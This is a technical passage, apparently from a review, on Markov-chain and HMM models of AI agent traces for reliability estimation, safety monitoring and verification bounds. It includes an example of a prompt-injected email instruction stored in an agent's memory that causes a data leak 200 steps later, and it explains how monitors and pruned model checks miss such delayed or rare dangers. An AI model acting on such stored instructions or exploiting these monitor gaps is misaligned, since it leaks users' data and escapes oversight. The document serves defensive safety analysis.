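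Their traces also provide evidence on the Markov property. Predicting SWE-agent's next activity took 1.07 bits per step on average with the latest activity as the state, but 0.69 bits with a model that used the last seven activities. An agent's latest activity is therefore a poor summary of its history, even for predicting one step ahead. However, adding one more activity to the context made their anomaly features slightly worse at predicting failure, lowering the mean area under the curve by 0.021.

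Early warning was harder than judging complete runs. A simple monitor based on repeated activities flagged failing SWE-agent runs after 32% of the trace on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. Cho and colleagues also measured how well the automaton's features ranked the runs based on the first quarter of each trace, and the area under the curve was 0.66.

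On the customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the traces of four language models could replay every trace from each of them. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and prompts shape an agent's behavior more than the choice of model does. But the result covers only which activities can follow each other, so two models can share all their transitions and still use the dangerous ones at very different rates.

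Memory can change those rates too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared agents with and without persistent memory on the same streams of ordinary emails and reported that the agents with memory committed more safety violations. The comparison does not establish why. A monitor whose predicates describe only the current email and the latest tool call would estimate the same risk for both kinds of agent.

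## Estimating agent reliability from clustered traces

A Markov chain fitted to agent traces can also estimate how reliably an agent completes its task. The chain needs two absorbing states, success and failure, which it cannot leave. The other states can come from clustering, so nobody has to write predicates for them.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a program that builds such a chain. It turns each step of a run into a list of features, such as the tool type, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups the steps using Ward clustering, which starts with each step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between steps and their cluster centers. The program tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which compares each step's distance to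 its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

With m clusters, a step has m + 2 possible outcomes: one of the clusters, success, or failure. TraceToChain counts each outcome and adds 1 to every count. Unlike ProbGuard, it does not rule out any transitions beforehand, so even a state such as "waiting" gets some chance of immediate success.

The program gives each probability a 95% credible interval and checks the intervals' widths by refitting the chain to resampled runs. One simulated agent left the waiting state 27 times and went directly to success once. The program estimates the probability of that transition at 0.057, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.153.

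### Success within d steps

Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the intermediate states, r the column of probabilities of moving directly to success, and e the row vector that has a 1 for the starting state and zeros elsewhere. The probability that a run is still going after t steps and succeeds on the next one is eQᵗr. Adding these probabilities for t = 0 to d − 1 gives the probability of success within d steps:

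R(d) = e(I + Q + … + Qᵈ⁻¹)r = e(I − Qᵈ)Nr, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

N is called the fundamental matrix. Its entry for states i and j is the expected number of visits to j in a run that starts in i. As d grows, Qᵈ shrinks to zero, so the probability of eventual success is eNr.

Suppose an agent alternates between planning and acting. Planning always leads to acting. Acting succeeds with probability 0.4, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends the agent back to planning. The matrices are

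Q = [0, 1; 0.5, 0] and N = [2, 2; 1, 2],

with semicolons separating the rows. Starting from planning, the agent acts twice on average and succeeds 40% of the time it acts, so its probability of eventual success is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Since Q² is half the identity matrix, R(d) = 0.8(1 − 0.5^(d/2)) for even d. The agent succeeds within two steps with probability 0.4, within four with 0.6 and within ten with 0.775.

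The fundamental matrix can also be used to estimate the effect of a small design change. Suppose a fallback tool turns half of the fatal failures into returns to planning, which raises the probability of returning from 0.5 to 0.55. The agent acts twice per run on average, and a return to planning leads to success with probability 0.8. The estimated gain in success probability is therefore 2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08. The exact gain is larger, at 0.089, because the agent also acts more often with the tool. Both figures assume that an agent rescued by the tool behaves like any other agent that is planning.

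A chain isn't needed to estimate the probability of eventual success. With plain counting, it only reproduces the share of recorded runs that succeeded, as it did for failures in the earlier ten-run example. Smoothing can make this estimate worse. If the agent above succeeds in eight of ten runs and visits each state 20 times, adding 1 to every count lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.71. A chain is more useful for estimating the time to success and the effects of design changes, although these estimates depend more heavily on the Markov property.

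### Repeated runs and shared difficulty

Benchmarks often run an agent k times on each task. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If every run is an independent draw from the same chain, with probability R of eventual success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ and pass^k = Rᵏ.

The success curve R(d) and both repeated-run measures then follow from the distribution of the time to success. The repeated-run measures depend only on that distribution's total probability, R.

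Runs of the same task are not independent draws if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 0.8, but the formulas for independent runs are wrong:

| Runs | All succeed, formula | All succeed, actual | At least one succeeds, formula | At least one succeeds, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
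| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.608 | 0.992 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.539 | 0.9997 | 0.9949 |

A hidden condition shared by the runs always makes pass^k higher than the formula predicts and pass@k lower, unless it has no effect on the chance of success. The formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an operator who relies on retries. In the example, all five runs fail together 16 times as often as the formula predicts.

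Real agents show this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs recorded by METR, an organization that tests AI models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

A shared condition can also link the outcomes of different tasks in one session, for example when an early mistake remains in the context window. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) represents this condition as the hidden state of an HMM that changes the chance of success on each task. Its experiments with Anthropic and OpenAI models suggest that ignoring the dependence can make reliability estimates overconfident. For example, 1,000 independent outcomes with a 90% success rate have a standard error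 of 0.9 percentage points. If the outcomes instead come from 100 sessions of ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes in the same session, the standard error is 1.8 points.

### TraceToChain's acceptance test

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the chain with a second-order model:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

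where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two models and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free probabilities. The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is positive. The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of success times in the successful runs with the distribution that the chain predicts. The chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried the tests on simulated data. They accepted all 30 collections of runs from a first-order chain. On 15 collections from a second-order chain, the success-time test alone rejected none, while AIC rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still misrepresent the steps leading to success, so passing the success-time test does not justify using the chain to estimate the effect of a design change.

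The time test can also miss errors in the success rate, because it uses only successful runs. If the planning agent succeeded with probability 0.2 and failed with probability 0.3 when it acted, its eventual success rate would be 0.4 instead of 0.8, but the distribution of success times would be exactly the same. Comparing the whole success curve with held-out runs would reveal the difference.

Both tests are also easier to pass with little data. With five intermediate states, the second-order model has about 120 more free probabilities, so AIC selects it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. On a small set of traces, even strong dependence on the previous state may not raise it that much.

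In the main validation study, the researchers simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, including ReAct and AutoGPT. For each framework, they fitted a chain to half of the runs and tested it on the other half. The largest gap between the predicted and observed success curves had a median of 0.048 across the seven frameworks and never exceeded 0.053. With only 200 test runs per framework, sampling alone can easily produce gaps of this size.

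However, the simulated runs came from absorbing Markov chains, and their features, though slightly noisy, nearly identified the true state. The study therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain where one exists, but it doesn't show that agents behave like one. The researchers postponed tests on raw runs from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because these tests need stable definitions of each step's features.

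### Machines extracted from real runs

Cho and colleagues used twelve public datasets, nearly all recorded rather than simulated, with 184 to 8,337 runs each. The agents wrote programs, browsed the web, operated desktop computers and answered customers. The extracted machines had 7 to 43 states.

The machines are small because each has one state per activity plus a starting state, and the datasets had only 6 to 42 activities, so their size is not a discovery about agents. In June 2026, Cho and colleagues described the result as the minimal automaton for the observed behavior. They corrected this in their August paper, where they describe it as a map of which activities directly follow which.

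The latest activity is nonetheless a useful state for short-term prediction. Across five datasets, predicting the next activity took an average of 2.44 bits from overall frequencies, 0.93 bits from the latest activity, and 0.73 bits from a model that also used the last seven activities. A first-order chain therefore achieved most of the improvement, though a low average does not guarantee that it predicts rare failures or long runs well.

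The machines replayed at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. They replayed successful and failed runs equally well, so replay alone predicted failure no better than guessing. Successful and failed runs differed in how often they used each state. In the SWE-agent programming data, 94.8% of successful runs reached the state for submitting a solution, compared with 55.7% of failed ones. Successful runs used 9 of the 25 states, while failed runs used all 25, but part of this difference may come from sample size, because there were more than five times as many failed runs as successful ones.

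Cho and colleagues calculated that 693 independent runs are enough to observe all 51 transitions in the SWE-agent machine with 95% confidence, if each occurs in at least 1% of runs. For transitions that occur in one run in 10,000, the same formula gives 69,300 runs. Their algorithm deletes any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of a state. This simplifies the machine, but in a safety analysis it could remove the only recorded instance of a dangerous action.

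### States and actions with too few examples

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measured how quickly examples run out as states become more detailed, using a multinational company's purchasing records. The records cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, produced by employees and conventional software rather than AI agents. Pal and Bhattacharya treated the next recorded activity as the action taken in each state and measured the share of steps with fewer than 1,000 examples:

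| Information in the state | States | State-action pairs | Steps in rare states | Steps with rare state-action pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and invoice-check rule | 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Also value and human or software actor | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

The last column is more relevant to an agent's reliability than the share of rare states, because an agent has to choose an action. The threshold of 1,000 is arbitrary, and lowering it to 200 reduces the last figure in the table from 12.5% to 4.6%. The measure also leaves out situations that never occurred in the records, and an AI agent may create these by doing things no employee did.

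Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that learned from the earliest 80% of cases and chose the most common next activity. It handed the decision to a person if the state had fewer than 50 examples, involved high values or had no next activity that was clearly the most common. A choice counted as correct only if it matched the recorded activity, so a reasonable alternative counted as an error.

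At one setting, multiplying the estimated probabilities of a correct choice at each step gave an average 40.4% chance that the agent would handle a whole case without an error, but the agent handled 49.6% of cases without one. Correct choices tend to occur together in routine cases, which makes a completely correct case more likely than the product of the step probabilities. Shared task difficulty has the same effect on pass^k.

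Even so, many steps can qualify for autonomous action while few cases qualify from start to finish. Under a stricter rule for handing over decisions, 53.3% of the steps in the full records qualified, but only 7.1% of whole cases did.

### Whether failure risk stays constant

In a chain with fixed transition probabilities, an agent in a given state is equally likely to fail at step 5 and at step 500. The overall risk of failure can still change as the run moves between states, unless the chain has only one intermediate state.

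Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considered the simplest case, in which the risk of failure per minute of human time is constant. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk is constant, this horizon is a half-life: the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one horizon. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is then about a third of the 50% horizon. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

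Zhao showed that a curve of success against task length cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight hours. The success rate falls by 29% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but by only 9% from eight hours to nine. The hourly risk of failure seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

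Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test of whether the risk of failure is constant within a task. If it is, two runs both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the risk rises during a task, the single task with the same success rate is less than twice as long, and if the risk falls, it is more than twice as long.

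Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the median leading model, the factor was about 1.3 in the older data release and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests rising risk. In the analyses he counts as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2, so they gave no evidence of falling risk.

The evidence that risk rises is less secure. Runs launched together may share technical problems, which would lower the factor, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. The interval was entirely below 2 for all five leading models in the older release, but for only three of the five he could test in the newer one. When he used all pairs of runs in the newer release but kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, the interval was not entirely below 2 for any of the ten. Difficulty might also increase faster than task length, and distinguishing this from rising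 risk within a task would require runs of the same task at several lengths.

Other researchers have studied the timing of failure directly. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded 84,540 runs in which an agent could claim a reward at any of 20 steps or keep waiting. Claiming ended the run and counted as failure. For each step, they estimated the risk among agents that were still waiting, using the regression

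logit h(t) = αₜ + Xβ,

where h(t) is the risk at step t, logit converts a probability to log-odds, and X describes the model and the experimental conditions. Each step has its own baseline αₜ, and a constant risk would make all the baselines equal. Bogdanov and colleagues found that the agents' stated reasons changed over time, with more impulsive explanations early on and more mentions of fatigue or costs and benefits later. Such explanations need not be the real causes, and claiming a reward early is very different from failing at a programming task.

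A run can also fail visibly long after the mistake that caused the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run. Since all the runs had failed, they can't be used to estimate how likely an early error is to cause failure. But the results suggest that two agents performing the same activity can face very different risks if one of them is already relying on a false belief.

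An analyst can check a fitted chain for this problem by comparing how often early and late visits to each abstract state lead to failure. If the rates differ, the analyst could expand the state to include the number of steps so far or whether an earlier tool call failed.

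## Long context windows and external memory

An early event can affect a later step only if some record of it survives. A language model running on its own keeps that record only in its context window, so the window's contents are a complete state. An agent that also keeps notes or files can still act on an event hundreds of steps after it has left the window.

### The window as an exact state

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a language model with a fixed vocabulary of T tokens and a fixed window of K tokens is exactly a finite Markov chain. Its states are all the sequences of one to K tokens. At each step, the model samples a token and the program appends it to the window, dropping the oldest token if the window is already full. The next token's distribution depends only on the current window, and the current window and the new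 token together determine the next window, so the Markov property holds.

A model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each sequence of one to three tokens. From 011, the chain drops the oldest token and moves to 110 or 111. Once the window is full, the chain stays among the eight three-token sequences. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer with this vocabulary and window, and obtained its whole transition matrix by running it on every possible input.

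A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 give 50,000⁴⁰⁹⁶ full windows, or about 10¹⁹²⁴⁷. The Bluetooth analysis mentioned earlier handled a little over 10¹⁰ states. Each window has at most 50,000 successors, so nearly all entries of the transition matrix are zero, but no computer could list the states. With a window of 128,000 tokens, which some small models accept, the exponent of 10 rises to about 601,000.

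The chain has a single long-run distribution over windows, which doesn't depend on the prompt. After n steps, the chain's probabilities differ from the long-run ones by at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. This bound is useless for a real model. The probabilities of reaching the 10¹⁹²⁴⁷ windows sum to 1, so ε can't exceed 10⁻¹⁹²⁴⁷, and the bound stays close to 1 for any text anyone will ever generate. Even in the 14-state model, the starting point affected the probabilities for about 300 steps at the usual sampling temperature, and it still affected them after a million steps at a low temperature. Safety questions about a single task concern what happens while the prompt still affects the output, so the long-run distribution doesn't answer them.

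Some programs summarize earlier text instead of dropping the oldest token. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a language model learns to replace each finished block of its reasoning with a summary, which shrinks an average block from about 1,150 tokens to 194. The window remains a complete state if the model writes the summary from the window alone, but the summary can omit something that matters later. Only 28% of the first-draft summaries for the training examples met the researchers' quality standard.

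### Checking only the likely continuations

Gross and colleagues use LLMChecker to build pruned chains that cover the likely continuations of one prompt, up to a maximum length. The user supplies a function that turns any text into a whole number, such as a count of gendered words. The tool gives every string its own state, even if two have the same count, so the chain is a tree. The model checker Storm then computes, for example, the probability of producing biased text within the length limit.

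The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact for the pruned process, but they only bound the language model's probability of producing biased text. If the pruned tree reaches biased text with probability p, and pruning discards paths with total probability r before they reach any, the true probability lies between p and p + r. For example, if each of three steps keeps exactly 90% of the probability and the pruned tree reaches no biased text, the true probability could be as high as 27%.

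The discarded tokens are also the ones most likely to matter for safety. Suppose a model begins an unsafe phrase with probability 0.01 at each step, and its three most likely tokens are always harmless. The tree then contains no unsafe text at any length, even though the model has an 18% chance of starting an unsafe phrase within 20 tokens.

The pruning does no harm if the deployed system samples from the same short list of tokens, because it never generates the discarded ones. The tool would then have to rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Gross and colleagues considered this but kept the original probabilities to stay close to the model's output. The result still covers only one prompt and a short continuation, whereas an agent may generate thousands of tokens before its first tool call returns.

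### When a short memory is enough

A much smaller chain may still predict well. *Prediction with a Short Memory* proves that, for any process whose past and future share a limited amount of information, I, the best chain on the last ℓ observations has an average Kullback–Leibler error of at most I/ℓ relative to a predictor that knows the whole past. Bad predictions must be rare because each badly predicted observation reveals something about the past. If I is 2 nats, a window of 100 observations has an average error of at most 0.02 nats per step.

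For English text, *I* doesn't seem to be limited. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well language models predict the next token of real text as the context grows. Predictions kept improving out to about 10,000 characters on web pages but seemed to level off on poetry. Distant passages may affect each other directly, or the model may be estimating some fixed property of the document, such as its topic, more and more precisely. The second explanation would help an analyst, because a small HMM can represent a fixed property. However, Scheibner and colleagues point out that once the topic is known, the text could have very little uncertainty left, less than half a bit per character.

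*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that text contains useful information at every distance measured, organized similarly at each scale. The information shared by adjacent passages of length C then grows as C^β, with β between 0 and 1, and no Markov chain of finite order can describe such text exactly. The chain in Zekri and colleagues' work describes the model that imitates the text, so the two results are consistent.

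Under this law, the information lost by cutting off the context at length C is proportional to C^(β−1). An earlier study that Lufkin and colleagues cite put β between 0.57 and 0.76, so halving the lost information would require a window 5 to 18 times longer. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead treat the last token alone as the state. They use this assumption to study how a model can learn new words, but acknowledge that it fails in practice.

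A safety analyst rarely needs to predict a model's exact next word. Much coarser events, such as whether the model refuses a request, could depend on much less of the past. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, tested this with a two-state chain that records whether the latest answer showed a behavior such as refusal. They ran 100 simulated conversations for each combination of three open-weight models and six datasets.

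The table gives the carryover, which is how many percentage points more likely the behavior is after an answer that showed it than after one that didn't. The first two columns of figures are averages over the three models. For the last column, Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and varied only whether the previous answer had shown the behavior.

| Behavior | Similar questions in a row | Unrelated questions | Same question (Llama only) |
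| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 14 | 6 | 13 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that a model's past behavior leads it to keep behaving the same way as long as the topic stays the same. For refusals, the similarity of the questions may explain most of the effect. If five requests in a row are about equally objectionable, a model may refuse all five without being influenced by its earlier answers. With the question held fixed, the carryover for refusals was only 17 and 5 points. This is a large drop, although the columns aren't strictly comparable because that test used one model and fewer questions.

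The latest answer had the strongest effect on the next one. The second and third most recent answers had much weaker but still positive effects, so the two-state chain is not quite Markov. In the chain for SORRY-Bench, an answer's influence is multiplied by 0.57 at each turn, falling to 0.4% after ten turns. If the refusals are caused by a sensitive topic that lasts for the whole conversation, the topic's influence doesn't fade like this, and the chain will underestimate long runs of refusals.

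An HMM can represent a lasting condition of this kind. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of benchmark reasoning tasks in one continuous conversation and coding tasks in another. They fitted HMMs to each session and chose the number of hidden states by how well each HMM predicted the last 30% of the session. They chose three states for Claude's reasoning and GPT's coding, and one state for the other two sessions, where modeling dependence between tasks did not improve the predictions.

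In Claude's reasoning session, the success rates in the three states were 95%, 16% and 66%, and the fitted chain stays in each state for between 16 and 45 tasks on average. Bad spells that long would matter a great deal if they were real, but using three states instead of one improved the log score by only 0.21 nats over the whole test segment, making the observed outcomes about 1.2 times as probable. For GPT's coding, the ratio was 1.3. On artificial data generated from a persistent hidden state, the gain was 21 nats.

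The HMM also gave a much wider interval for Claude's reliability than a model of independent tasks, a difference Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues attribute to dependence between tasks. But when they shuffled the tasks, which should remove that dependence, the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. On artificial data with independent outcomes, the HMM's interval was 0.146 wide and the simpler model's was 0.026. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting three states. The researchers caution that their sessions aren't direct evidence of what accumulated context does in real use.

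### External memory as missing state

Those conversations always fit in the context window, but many agents also keep information outside it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent forms a query from its current situation, retrieves matching entries, acts, and then adds, merges or deletes entries. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), the store is a set of text files that persist between sessions. One holds current facts about the user, another links each topic to a dated history, and others contain reusable procedures.

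Two agents can therefore have identical windows but different files, and behave differently once they retrieve something. Including the files in the state restores the Markov property. *Memento-Skills* (2026) does this for an agent that rewrites its own library of skills, and *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) proves the general result for an environment combined with a controller's memory. The reasoning is the same as for the product of a memory controller and its environment, discussed earlier.

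An old entry can return to the prompt at any time because retrieval usually ignores age. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), a typical system turns the query and each entry into vectors, scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's, and puts the highest-scoring few into the prompt. Conventional systems give every entry the same weight. A note about quarterly reports can go unused for months and then rank first when someone asks for a quarterly report.

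The original mistake may also be hard to find. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stores a user's preference correctly and later overwrites it with a wrong one, which causes a failure long afterwards. They collected 160 failures from four memory systems and asked language models to identify the operation responsible. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19% of cases when it read the log directly, and in 46% when it could search a record of each operation's inputs and outputs. The model also had the correct answer to the question that was answered wrongly, which a monitor would not have.

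Including the external memory store in the state makes the state complete but may prevent it from ever recurring. In *MemRL* (2026), the memory is a list of past situations, actions and rewards, and the set of possible lists is infinite. An agent that adds an entry at every step and never deletes one can't be in the same full state twice in a run. Nearly every transition in the traces would then appear exactly once, and estimating its probability from counts would give 1.

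If the chain's states leave out the external memory, they can recur, but their transition probabilities may change as the memory grows. *Memento-Skills* reports accuracies 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points above a static baseline on two benchmarks, with no change to the language model. A chain fitted to the agent's first hundred tasks would soon stop matching its behavior.

### A stored instruction that acts 200 steps later

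For example, an office agent might read an email asking it to send the next quarterly report to an outside address. In 10% of runs, the agent saves this request as a note. The email soon drops out of the context window, and the agent spends the next 200 steps on routine work that looks the same with or without the note. Then the user asks for the quarterly report. If the note exists, the agent retrieves it and sends the report outside with probability 0.8. Without the note, it never sends the report outside, so 8% of all runs end in a leak.

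A Markov chain whose state is the agent's latest activity gives the correct overall risk, but it assigns a risk of 8% to every routine step of every run. The true risk is 80% in runs with the note and zero in the rest. A monitor that intervenes when the chain's estimate exceeds 10% therefore never intervenes before the report request arrives.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. Adding the previous activity, or even the previous hundred, to the state doesn't improve predictions, because the note has no visible effect until the end. Adding the note itself improves the log loss by only 0.23 nats per run, or about 0.001 nats per step. The bound from *Prediction with a Short Memory* still holds, since it limits only the average error. The paper suggests judging predictions at selected steps instead, which here means the step after the report request.

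### Ways to represent the memory

The most direct remedy is to add a predicate on the memory's contents, such as "the store contains an instruction from an outsider". This at most doubles the number of states, and the estimated risk of a leak rises to 80% as soon as the agent saves the note, which leaves 200 steps to delete it. However, somebody has to think of the predicate beforehand, and a program has to evaluate it on free text. If the program misses a fifth of such notes, the runs it marks as clean still have a 1.7% risk of a leak.

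*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) decides when an agent should read or write using a similar state, which combines task progress with signals about the memory's condition. Its theoretical guarantees apply to an idealized problem that doesn't change over time, which the paper distinguishes from the real system, whose memory keeps changing. Even with good predicates, the probabilities still need to be refit as the memory changes.

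To use information from 200 steps earlier, a higher-order Markov chain would have to track all 200 steps. With five possible activities at each step, that allows more than 10¹³⁹ histories. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021) compares a fixed window of recent events with a memory the player controls, in a game of repeated choices between two slot machines. A window holding the last m choices and results needs 4^m states. If the player instead decides what to remember using M memory states, combining these with the latest choice and result gives 4M states. Keeping one yes-or-no fact for 200 rounds therefore takes about 10¹²⁰ states with the window and eight with the controlled memory.

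An HMM can store such a fact just as compactly, provided the fitting algorithm finds it. Going from five fully connected states to ten adds 70 free transition probabilities, so with a log-likelihood gain of 0.23 nats per run, the larger model would have the lower AIC only after about 300 runs. The trace must also contain evidence of the fact. If the agent saves a note in every run and the log doesn't record what it wrote, the probability the HMM assigns to the dangerous note existing stays at 10% until the report request.

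Counters and stacks suit other kinds of memory. A counter can track the number of unreviewed notes or the time since an event, like the countdown in ProbGuard's driving tests. A stack can represent interrupted work, where the agent pauses one task to do another and then returns to the first. Neither records what a note contains. An unlimited counter or stack also makes the number of states infinite, so the analyst has to set a maximum or use specialized methods. For stacks, these methods replace the linear equations with polynomial ones.

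The operator can also change the agent instead of the model, by clearing the agent's memory between tasks. *AtomMem* (2026), which trains agents to manage their own memory, treats the store as part of the environment and resets it regularly. In the office example, deleting the agent's notes before the report request removes the danger. Resetting the memory before every task also makes each task start from the same condition, so states recur and the counts from different tasks can be combined. The agent loses whatever it learned, though restoring a reviewed copy of the memory before each task would preserve the useful notes. A reset works only if it covers every place where the agent can write. If the agent saved the instruction in a shared document or calendar entry that was not reset, it can read the instruction again.

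## Which verified properties carry over to the real system

A model checker proves statements about the finite model. Whether they also hold for the network or agent depends on how the analyst built the model and on the kind of property. For example, a risk estimate can be accurate over 20 steps but useless over 500. A chain with the right average waiting time can still give the wrong probability of meeting a deadline.

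### How the error grows with the number of steps

The basic transfer bound assumes that after every possible history, the chain's distribution over the next abstract state is within total variation distance ε of the system's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For example, a 70–30 split and a 60–40 split are 0.1 apart.

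To derive the bound, start the system and the chain in the same abstract state and run them side by side. As long as their histories match, their next-step distributions differ by at most ε. It is then possible to draw the two next states jointly, so that each has its correct distribution and they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs therefore match for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. If they match, any event E that depends only on those steps happens in both runs or in neither, so

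|P_system(E) − P_chain(E)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

| Error per step (ε) | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a bound of this form for similar states, including those in continuous spaces, and shows that no smaller bound holds in general. In its example, one state never leads to failure and the other leads to it with probability ε at each step. After T steps, the failure probabilities are 0 and 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

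An analyst can also choose the largest acceptable error first and then calculate how many steps the chain can cover. With ε = 0.01 and an acceptable error of 0.1, it can cover ten steps. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) gives a similar method for choosing the number of steps based on a distance between two chains.

Establishing ε is difficult. Bian and Abate give a sufficient condition: any two concrete states in the same group must have the same labels, and their probabilities of moving into any collection of groups must differ by at most ε. They checked this condition for a weather model with known equations, dividing humidity into 1,000 intervals. The finite chain gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, compared with the exact value of 0.3658. Nobody has such equations for a language-model agent and its surroundings, and although sampling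 pairs of histories can reveal that ε is large, it cannot prove that ε is small.

### Why matching on average is not enough

The merged tool-call chain has the correct average probability of leaving X, 0.5, but the true probability is always 0.9 or 0.1. So ε is 0.4, and the bound for 20 steps is almost 1.

Measuring the error after each history separately before averaging would help. If the average total variation over the system's own runs is ε̄, the chain's probability of an event within the first T steps is off by at most Tε̄. However, long histories rarely repeat, so the traces don't contain enough data to measure these errors. The bound also applies only to inputs like the recorded ones and to predictions made at the start of a run. A monitor makes predictions partway through a run, where a chain can be badly wrong even if its overall risk estimate is right, as happened with the agent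 with the stored instruction.

Merging states because each is similar to a neighbor can also break the condition. For example, 101 states might have probabilities of failing on the next step of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Neighbors differ by only 0.01, but an algorithm that keeps merging neighbors puts all 101 into one group. An earlier state that always leads to the first of these states then looks identical to one that always leads to the last, although their probabilities of failing within two steps are 0 and 1. Bian and Abate use this construction to show that a weaker definition of similarity, used in some earlier work, gives no useful bound.

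Rare events need a relative bound. With ε = 0.0001, the error over 100 steps can be 0.01. If the chain predicts a failure probability of 0.001, the true value could then be anywhere between 0 and 0.011. Suppose instead that after every history, the system's probability of each next state is at most 1 + η times the chain's. Multiplying along each path and adding up the paths gives

P_system(E) ≤ (1 + η)ᵀ P_chain(E).

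With η = 0.01, a predicted risk of 0.001 over 100 steps means a true risk of at most 0.0027. This condition is harder to meet because the chain must give a positive probability to every move the system can make, and even the rarest moves' probabilities must have small relative error.

### Five kinds of property

**One-step rules.** A chain's probability for a single move is off by at most ε. This bound isn't enough to prove that an agent never emails a file without permission, but a program that blocks unauthorized emails can enforce the rule without a chain. The program may still depend on an unreliable detector, such as one that looks for personal data. If a leak requires two detectors to fail and each misses 1% of cases, the leak probability is 0.01% when their errors are independent but can reach 1% when they miss the same cases. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI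 Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however such errors are correlated.

The horizon bound applies directly to the probability of **reaching a state within T steps**, but the computed probability must satisfy its threshold by a margin larger than the error. If the chain gives a risk of 0.05 within 20 steps and ε is 0.001, the true risk is at most 0.07. The requirement "at most 0.1" carries over, but "at most 0.06" remains undecided. In a PCTL formula with one probability threshold inside another, every threshold needs its own margin. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) tracks the one-step error through bounded PCTL formulas by replacing exact probabilities with intervals.

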